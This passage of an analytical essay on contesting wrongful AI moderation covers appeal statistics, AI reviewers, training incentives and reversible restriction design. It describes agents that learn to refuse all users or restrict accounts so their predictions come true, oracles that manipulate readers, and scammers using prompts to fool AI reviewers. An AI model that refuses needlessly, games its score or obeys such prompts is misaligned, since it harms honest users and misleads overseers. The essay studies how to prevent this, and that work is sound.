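Suspended users fared worst. More than 5,000 of their disputes fell within the centre's remit, but by the end of March platforms had supplied the content in fewer than 150, or about 3%. When the centre asked for the last post that led to a suspension, platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find it or sent the short description from the user's profile instead. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review. That is well below its rate for other disputes, but platforms may have supplied evidence mainly when it supported their decisions.

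The centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, and wrongful bans often involve one or the other. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

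Winning a dispute often changes nothing. Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't get consistent information about what platforms do after its decisions, but another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, asks them systematically. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports User Rights' results for 2025. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, but the share of complainants who got what they asked for was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and less than 7% for Meta's platforms.

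Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the other three for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in more disputes and closer cooperation. Their figures also come from people persistent enough to file a complaint with an outside body. Still, the gap between 84.4% and less than 7% is so large that an auditor who looked only at the reversal rate would have badly misjudged how Meta's users fared.

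The report by Eder and colleagues also describes a quicker route, in which User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and the platform can reverse its decision before anyone rules on the dispute. This settled 35.8% of completed cases overall, but over half at one platform and about 2% at another. A platform that often reverses its decisions at this stage probably could have done so when users first complained.

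### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance has the same combination of few appeals and many reversals. Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans under the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, often require doctors to get approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy research group, found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million approval requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the denials that were appealed.

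Insurers therefore reversed about 10% of all the denials. If the denials that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, another 2.3 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a doctor may win by sending documents that the insurer hadn't seen. An auditor could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Waiting also harms patients more than it harms most social media users, since a patient who wins after two months may have gone without treatment.

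### Meta's automated appeals

By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of the review requests at Meta, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites. For some kinds of violation, the company wanted to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

It is harder to tell who decides appeals against losing a whole account. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that Meta planned to keep people in a large role in these appeals. Constantin writes that in March Meta announced it would give AI more power over both bans and appeals, and that months later it laid off staff who did this work. Both reports could be true if people handle only some of the appeals.

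An appeals process can score well on speed while giving users little chance to contest a decision. Several users say Meta quickly rejected their appeals and refused any further review. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram until Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta turned her down and told her she could not ask for another review. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian press reports, Meta closed her case within minutes, barred her from appealing again, and told her only that her account "doesn't follow our rules".

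These stories can't show how often Meta is wrong, because journalists look for the worst cases. Meta's spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. He added that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. But an auditor can't calculate the AI's error rate from the 13% figure without knowing the staff's. If staff make mistakes in 10% of cases, the AI's rate is 8.7%, and if they make them in 40%, it is nearly 35%.

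Meta also says, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. This figure compares mistakes with everything posted, most of which nobody would ever remove, but someone whose post has disappeared needs to know what share of removals were wrong. Suppose people posted 300 billion items and Meta removed one billion, 200 million of them wrongly. One removal in five would be a mistake, but the published figure would be under 0.07%.

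MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, has raised "serious questions" about due process when Meta disables accounts. Meta can provide faster human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, a court ordered it to treat both candidates equally, and Wallace reports that Meta's listed measures included a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could hardly do this for every user, but an auditor could ask how long ordinary users wait for a human review and how many never get one.

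### Can an AI judge appeals against another AI?

An AI reviewer can read every appeal at once and apply the same standard at any hour. If it judged appeals as well as a careful person, it would remove the main reason for long waits. But it may make the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

Suppose the operator of the imaginary assistant uses a second model to judge appeals, and all 1,980 wrongly flagged users appeal. In tests on the whole user base, the second model wrongly flags 2% of innocent users, the same rate as the original detector. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second model would clear 98% of the wrongly flagged users, or about 1,940 people.

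But models trained on similar data tend to misjudge the same people. If 60% of the second model's mistakes fall on people the detector also wrongly flagged, it will uphold 1,188 wrongful flags and clear only 792 people. Its overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a company could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate even though the model rejects most innocent people who appeal.

An auditor should therefore test an AI reviewer on people the detector is known to have misjudged. The random sample contained 120 requests that the operator had refused and that later proved harmless. The auditor can ask the AI reviewer to judge these requests from the original records, without revealing the outcomes. If the reviewer grants only 48 of the 120, it corrects about 40% of the detector's mistakes.

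Counting successful appeals won't reveal errors shared by the system and the people checking it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when the original system, the reviewer and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, reversals fall and measured accuracy rises. Human reviewers can also make the same mistakes as an AI if they learned from the same rulebook or can see its verdict before reaching their own.

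In an appeal, gathering new evidence may matter more than getting a second opinion. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026), a paper from Amazon and Purdue University, studied appeals from suspended sellers on a large shopping site. After a first reviewer rejected each appeal, a more expert reviewer looked at it again. Reviewers had carried out more than twice as many checks, such as looking up a supplier or confirming that an invoice was genuine, in the cases where the expert overturned the rejection as in the others.

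A language model that sees only the first reviewer's file can't know what those checks would find, and it may simply invent a plausible answer. The system in the paper works differently:

1. It finds similar past appeals and lists the checks that the experts made.
2. It looks for evidence in the new appeal that would satisfy each check.
3. If an essential piece is missing, it asks for it, for example the original purchase invoice.
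4. Otherwise, it approves or rejects the appeal.

The table shows how often different versions agreed with the experts.

| Version | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| Language model shown similar past cases | 63.0% |
| Language model that can ask for more evidence | 87.5% |
| Full system | 95.8% |

Giving the model past cases alone made it worse, while letting it ask for evidence made it much better. Part of that improvement comes from the scoring, because a justified request for evidence counted as agreement and the plain model couldn't make one. The paper's totals also imply a test set of only about 25 cases, so each case was worth about four percentage points.

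The live results are more convincing. Du and colleagues report that the system agreed with the experts in 132 of 136 appeals, or 97.1%, although they also give the figure as 96.3%. The experts had approved all 47 appeals that the system approved. The system rejected one seller whom the experts reinstated, and asked for more evidence in three cases that they rejected. Because there were only 47 approvals, the true rate of mistaken approvals could still be as high as 6%.

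The system can also agree with experts and still be wrong. If the site's policy wrongly treats a common type of invoice as suspicious, both the experts and the system will turn away honest sellers, and the agreement rate will stay high. Finding this mistake requires an outside check, such as letting a few randomly chosen rejected sellers trade under supervision.

The system's record suggests that a cautious way to use an AI reviewer is to let it approve appeals on its own and send all the others to a person. In the live test, this would have reduced the experts' work by about a third, from 136 appeals to 89. A person would also have reviewed the appeal of the one honest seller whom the system rejected.

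That arrangement gives scammers a reason to trick the AI into approving their appeals. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A scammer who finds wording that persuades an AI reviewer can use it thousands of times a day, whereas a human reviewer would probably notice the repetition. The auditor's paired tests should therefore include guilty accounts whose appeals come from people paid to fool the reviewer.

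## How should an agent be trained and built to keep the exit open?

Audits and appeals correct an agent's mistakes after people have suffered from them. Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by changing the score the agent learns from, and limit the rest by changing the software that stores its judgements and acts on them.

### What an ordinary training score leaves out

Suppose developers train the imaginary assistant to decide which requests to help with, and count one misuse as nine times as bad as one wrongful refusal. The table compares the real harm of each result with the harm recorded in the training data.

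| Result | Real cost | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helps an honest user | 0 | 0 |
| Helps a misuser | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses an honest user | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses a misuser | 0 | 0 |

Nobody sees what a refused user would have done, so the agent isn't penalized for a wrongful refusal. If two of every 100 requests are misuses, and helping with a misuse does 9 units of harm while a wrongful refusal does 1, then helping with all 100 does 18 units of harm and refusing them all does 98. The recorded harms are 18 and 0, so the agent learns to refuse everyone.

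Developers could also give the agent a point for each honest request it helps with. It would then help whenever it predicted a chance of misuse below 10%, which is the right policy if its predictions are correct. But if it wrongly puts a group's chance of misuse at 30%, it will refuse the whole group, and the mistake will never show up in its score.

Rewarding accurate predictions can make things worse. Suppose an agent gets a point for correctly predicting whether a flagged user will break a rule in the next month, and can also restrict the user's account. If it leaves the account alone, 30% of these users break a rule. If it restricts the account, 80% do, because many open a second account to finish their work, which is against the rules. The table shows the agent's average score.

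| | Predicts a violation | Predicts no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the account alone | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Restricts the account | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The agent scores highest by restricting every user and predicting that each will break a rule. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but 50 more of every 100 users break a rule.

### Scoring predictions that nobody acts on

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. They worried that a very capable oracle would choose answers that manipulate its readers, so they designed a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

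1. The oracle predicts some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated program waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer, I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a measure of accuracy such as −(F − o)². A hidden answer can't influence F, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody ever read its answer.

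Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was public, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. An oracle scored on public results could have been exactly right about that company by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then have been 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

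*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the oracle's incentives in a diagram. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens after people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing what happens then. According to the paper, similar solutions should work for incentive problems in many other settings.

A misuse detector could use the same idea. For a random 1% of flagged accounts, the operator would record the detector's score, hide it from every person and program that could act on it, and train the detector only on what those users did next. In the running example, this would cover about 29 of the 2,880 flagged accounts, roughly 20 of them innocent. Training would then no longer reward the detector for predictions that came true because of restrictions. The detector would also learn to predict what users do with full access, which is what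 the operator needs to know.

The operator would have to hide the score completely. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A backup detector that restricted accounts whose scores were hidden would spoil the test in the same way. The outcome also has to be something a program can measure, such as whether a user wrote malware with the assistant within 90 days, rather than whether the user is a dangerous person.

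About nine of the 29 users would misuse the system if they had full access. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go missing only in the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. This would spare possible victims, but the planning model would have to represent how flagged users behave with full access, and an operator that restricts all of them has no data on that.

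The same paper points out that people who ask about future risks usually want the prediction to turn out false, because a good warning leads someone to prevent the harm. If developers scored a detector on what happened after the operator acted, they would penalise it for its most useful warnings.

### A gate that censors its own training data

Hiding some predictions removes the incentive to make them come true, but an agent that decides whom to help also needs a score for its decisions. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, analyse a system with a similar gap in its data. A cheap model estimates which tasks are worth an expensive model's effort, a gate passes on only those above a cutoff, and the results retrain the cheap model. The paper is about saving computing power, so its gate turns away tasks and not people, but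 the mathematics also applies to an assistant that turns away users:

p_train(i) ∝ p_cand(i) × e(i)

Here p_cand(i) is how often case i comes up, e(i) is the chance that the gate lets it through, and p_train(i) is how often it appears in the training data. For cases below the cutoff, e(i) is zero, so the model never learns from them. Wang and colleagues recognise this as the selective-labels problem and think it needs theoretical work more than any other problem their framework raises.

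Making the gate's choices more random doesn't help, because it only changes which cases above the cutoff are chosen. Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to include rejected cases. In an exploration mixture, the system follows the gate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws from all cases, including those below the cutoff. In an audit sample, it lets through a fixed share of the rejected cases, regardless of their scores. The system then weights each result by 1/e(i), the correction for missing outcomes described earlier.

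Developers could use an audit sample to penalize the agent for wrongful refusals. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 requests, and a separate program grants a random 20 of them under supervision. If 12 of the 20 prove harmless, the agent has wrongly refused about 600 requests, and training can penalize it for that many. The estimate is rough, and the true number could easily be anywhere from about 400 to 800. The program should draw the sample after the agent has decided, so that the agent can't treat those requests differently.

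By the nine-to-one standard, helping with all 1,000 requests would have led to a penalty of 3,600, so refusing them all was still better. But the charge gives the agent a reason it would otherwise lack to find out which requests belong to the 600, for example by asking users what they need the answer for.

Wang and colleagues also list cases that a system should let through even though its predictor would reject them. These include unfamiliar cases, cases where a wrongful rejection would be catastrophic, and cases where the score measures the wrong thing, so that rejecting them hides the evidence of the mistake. Their analysis suggests that once a predictor is accurate on most cases, its remaining losses come mainly from blind spots. Novelists could be a blind spot for a misuse detector, and its errors on them would barely lower its average accuracy.

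### Rewarding agents for preserving people's options

Some researchers have tried to use the reward itself to preserve future options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The method is meant to prevent side effects such as breaking a vase while doing another task. It would do little for a wrongly flagged user, because it measures the agent's options, not the user's. Refusing a request is also close to doing nothing, so the penalty for refusing would be close to zero.

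Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a method that comes closer in the same year, called assistance via empowerment. It rewards an assistant for increasing a person's influence over what happens next, without requiring it to know the person's goal. An agent trained this way would lose reward by refusing to help the novelist. But it would lose just as much by refusing to help a scammer, because the reward doesn't count the influence the victims would lose.

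A general count of options can also miss the one that matters. If an assistant with 100 features is rewarded for the share of them the novelist can use, it would still score 99% after permanently blocking the only feature the novelist needs.

Developers could instead reward the agent directly for letting honest users prove a flag wrong. They would simulate honest flagged users who offer true explanations and documents, and scammers who offer fake ones. The agent would be rewarded for restoring a larger share of the honest users than of the scammers, so restoring everyone or no one would earn it nothing.

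The gap alone is a poor reward, though, because it can favor a policy that does more harm than good. Restoring 40% of honest users and 8% of imitators gives a gap of 32 points, while restoring 50% and 17% gives 33. Among the 2,880 flagged accounts, the first policy restores 792 innocent users and 72 misusers, and the second restores 990 and 153. If each restored misuser counts as much as nine wrongful restrictions, the harm is equivalent to 648 wrongful restrictions under the first policy and 1,377 under the second, which exceeds the 990 that the second policy reverses. The reward should therefore weight each rate by the number of people and the harm involved. This proposal is untested and would be only as good as the simulated users.

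### Choosing the mildest action that works

Even a well-trained agent will misjudge some people, so the software around it should make those mistakes small and easy to undo. The design below covers the steps from choosing an action based on a judgement to correcting that judgement.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, asks agents to favour actions that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can undo to those the user would have to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to clean up their email, and the assistant offers to archive old promotional messages instead of deleting them. These rules are for tasks that agents do for a user, but they also suit restrictions on the user. For example, an operator that closes an account could keep the owner's files until the appeal deadline has passed.

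The table compares four responses to a user whose chance of misuse is 31%. The figures for each action are invented, and the unit of cost is one wrongful suspension. The expected cost is

0.31 × (share of misuse that still happens) × 9 + 0.69 × (cost to an innocent user)

| Action | Misuse prevented | Cost to an innocent user | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 2.79 |
| Ask about the purpose | 30% | 0.05 | 1.99 |
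| Limit risky requests until a review | 85% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Suspend the account | 95% | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Limiting risky requests is best here, and suspension is better only when the chance of misuse exceeds 47%. The calculation understates the case for a limit, because a user with partial access, unlike a suspended one, keeps producing evidence about themselves.

### Recording the judgement

The agent should save what it observed separately from what it inferred. A record for the novelist might look like this:

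| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | Four questions about poison doses, with links to the full conversation |
| Inference | Possible plan to poison someone |
| Confidence | 31% |
| Other explanations | Fiction, medicine, pest control |
| Action | Limit on questions about doses |
| Date | 3 March |
| Expiry | 1 June |
| Recipients | None |

If the record contained only the words "high risk", another model might treat the label as new evidence. The detector's flag raised the novelist's chance of misuse from the base rate of 1% to 31%. A second model that treated the flag as an independent signal of the same strength would raise it again, to 95%. The same four questions would count twice, and the novelist's temporary limit would become a suspension even though the novelist had done nothing else.

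The expiry date matters because software rarely deletes a record unless it is programmed to. OpenAI's Model Spec already limits its agents' authority in this way by requiring every agreed scope of work to include a timer, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. An operator could likewise set judgements about people to expire after a period that depends on the kind of risk.

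Detailed records also threaten privacy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends giving each audience only the part of the record it needs, with a shared identifier linking each part to the event it describes. A developer may need every step the agent took, while the affected person needs to know what happened, who was responsible and how to correct it.

### Telling the person and hearing the reply

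A useful notice names the restriction, its end date and the evidence that could lift it. The assistant might tell the novelist that it will limit questions about poison doses until 1 June, and that a publisher's confirmation of the book could end the limit sooner. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users by quietly applying hidden instructions. It makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and a secret risk score could easily be marked that way.

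Operators could also show users more of what a model infers about them. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard that displays a chatbot's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class during the conversation and lets the user change them. In a small study, users appreciated seeing the estimates and found that this helped expose biased answers.

A misuse detector's display should let users correct factual errors, such as a record of a message they didn't send, and challenge inferences with evidence. It can't let users edit everything, because scammers would set their own risk to zero. ChatGPT's age setting already works roughly this way.

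New evidence should be combined with the original observations, not with an old label. In the earlier example of a requirement that tests who is innocent, 60% of innocent users and 10% of misusers could complete the requirement. Completing it divides the odds that a user is a misuser by six, which lowers the novelist's chance of misuse from 31% to 7%, below the 10% threshold under which the assistant should help. If the flag had already been counted twice in the record, the same evidence would lower the chance only from 95% to 77%.

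A user's silence is harder to handle. In the same example, 40% of innocent users and 90% of misusers send nothing, so a detector that treated silence as evidence would raise a silent user's chance of misuse from 31% to 51%. The novelist would then lose their account because they have no publisher. The inference is statistically sound, but it penalises people who can't use an offer meant to help them. An operator should therefore count evidence in a person's favour but not count its absence against them, even though this makes the detector slightly less accurate.

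If the user still disagrees, the challenge should go to a separate reviewer. Shi and DiFranzo say operators should disclose who or what does the check, what evidence it sees, how that differs from the evidence behind the original action, and what happens when the check fails. They don't count running the same model again as independent unless there is some real separation. According to Wang and colleagues, a checker that uses the larger model's internal features is more accurate but shares its blind spots, while one that reads the case independently is more likely to make different mistakes.

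### Reports to other people

An agent should not be able to send a report about its user on its own. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, including by whistleblowing. Human reviewers at OpenAI handle any referrals to the police. Anthropic also tells Claude, for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

The human reviewer needs to see the whole exchange, including the assistant's replies, which the officer in the Florida stalking case did not see. The report to the police should separate what the user wrote from what the reviewer inferred. It should also state how confident the reviewer is, list other possible explanations, and give a contact for corrections. Otherwise the police may read "possible plan to poison someone" as an established fact.

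If the operator later finds that its report was wrong, it has to reach everyone who received the report. Suppose it told the police and a parent, and each of them told two other people. Correcting only the police and the parent leaves four people who still believe the false report. The operator should therefore ask each recipient to pass the correction on and confirm that they have. It can't force them to, and the person it reported may still be on a list somewhere, so that person should get a copy of the correction to show to others. Shi and DiFranzo similarly point out that restoring a saved version of a file doesn't take back a message that an agent has already sent.

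### Two users with the same score

On 3 March, the novelist asks four questions about poison doses, and the detector puts the chance of misuse at 31%. The assistant limits answers about doses but keeps helping with the plot, the characters and the history of poisoning trials. The notice explains how to get the limit lifted. The novelist hasn't written the chapter yet but has a contract, which the publisher confirms directly to the operator. Two days later, a reviewer who hasn't seen the score lifts the limit. The operator marks the judgement as mistaken and adds the case to the training data, so that the next crime writer is less likely to set off the detector.

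Without a publisher, the novelist would have to wait until 1 June for full answers about doses, but would lose nothing else. If new questions then set off the detector again, the reviewer would see the earlier explanation and could correct the cause.

Suppose a man who plans to kill his uncle asks the same four questions on the same day. He gets the same score, limit and notice. He claims to be a novelist and sends a forged letter, but the publisher he names has never heard of him, so the reviewer leaves the limit in place. Two weeks later, the man asks the assistant how to hide a bitter taste in his uncle's coffee, and mentions that they are meeting on Sunday.

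This is new and much stronger evidence, so the operator suspends the account immediately and a human reviewer sends the full conversation to the police. Nobody warns the man. The record includes a date by which the operator must tell him about the report, unless the police ask for a delay, so that he can dispute it if the coffee was part of a scene in a play.

A more careful murderer would have revealed nothing and asked his questions again after the limit lapsed, or looked up the doses in a library. The design can't stop him, and a permanent ban might not either. A ban would also exclude every novelist with the same record.

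### What the laboratories tell their models

In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to assume users have good intentions and to refuse a request only when a rule requires it. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) takes the opposite approach to age, making the teen version the default when a user's age is in doubt. The difference is reasonable because an adult can prove their age far more easily than an honest person can prove their intentions. But the cautious default is fair only if proving age really is easy.

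The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions based on indirect or inconclusive information. It also gives the example of someone who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister. Claude should refuse, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the person says they were joking. A new conversation starts without that wariness unless the product carries information over, but within the original conversation, a person who really was joking may have no way to clear it up.

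Anthropic also wants Claude to always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. This gives users only a weak exit, but it is better than giving them an incomplete answer without telling them it is incomplete.

Written rules don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that the models in use don't fully follow it. OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the rules. But the rules cover only the model, and separate parts of the product handle monitoring, memory and enforcement. A model could follow every rule while another program suspended the user without an explanation.

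### How rarely agent systems describe an exit

Shi and DiFranzo looked for these safeguards in 63 public documents about AI agents that write code, use websites or serve customers. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The table shows how many documents described each function.

| Function | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
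| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| A record of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause for checking before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge the action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

Only one of the 63 documents clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a paper on designing contestable AI in general rather than on an actual agent system. Yet 30 clearly acknowledged that agents affect people other than their users. A coworker whose record an agent changes may see only that the record is different, without knowing that an agent changed it or whom to ask.

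The counts measure only what the documents describe, so the systems may have safeguards that nobody wrote about. One researcher did the coding, and the sample isn't representative. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their technical detail, so a developer who had built a working appeals route had a fair chance to mention it. At the least, someone building an agent today will find many published examples of how to record its actions and almost none of how to let people contest them.

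The law has a similar gap for AI systems themselves. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 sets of rules on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explained when it could start again.

Perez also describes a June 2026 order from the US government that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages as it dealt with the problem behind the order. An operator that can't tell flagged users apart is likewise likely to restrict too many people, but it can also restore access in stages as evidence comes in.

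### Does an open exit help abusers?

The main objection to this design, raised earlier against exits in general, is that notices and second attempts also help dishonest people. OpenAI keeps some detailed policies confidential, partly because a policy against revealing dangerous information may contain that information.

The running example gives a rough limit on how much of this harm an operator should accept. Telling every flagged user about the appeal would free about 446 more innocent people, as calculated earlier. If letting one misuser back in counts as much as freeing nine innocent people, the benefit outweighs the harm as long as the notices lead to fewer than 50 more of the 900 misusers getting back in. An operator could estimate that number by notifying a random half of flagged users and comparing the two halves.

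Hiding a restriction also protects the detector less than it seems to, because a determined scammer can open ten accounts, send a different message from each and see which ones the operator limits. An honest user has one account and no reason to experiment, so secrecy keeps more information from honest users than from scammers.

Operators can limit what each notice reveals. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another kind of oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. An operator could choose each explanation from a list of eight, such as "questions about poison doses" or "unusually frequent requests", so that each conveys at most three bits of information. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. A scammer with ten accounts could collect ten explanations, so the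 operator should watch for accounts that seem to be testing the detector together.

Repeated appeals are easier to control. The operator can require new evidence each time and treat ten versions of the same story as one appeal. Innocent users lose little, because they can appeal again when the chapter is finished or the publisher replies.

The objection holds for the most serious dangers. Suppose readmitting one misuser would be 1,000 times as bad as wrongly restricting one innocent user. Notices that freed 446 innocent people would then do more harm than good if they helped even one misuser return. An operator that suspects someone of building a biological weapon should not tell them what raised the suspicion. It can still keep a dated record, have a second person review the case, and require a senior staff member to approve each further delay in telling the suspect.
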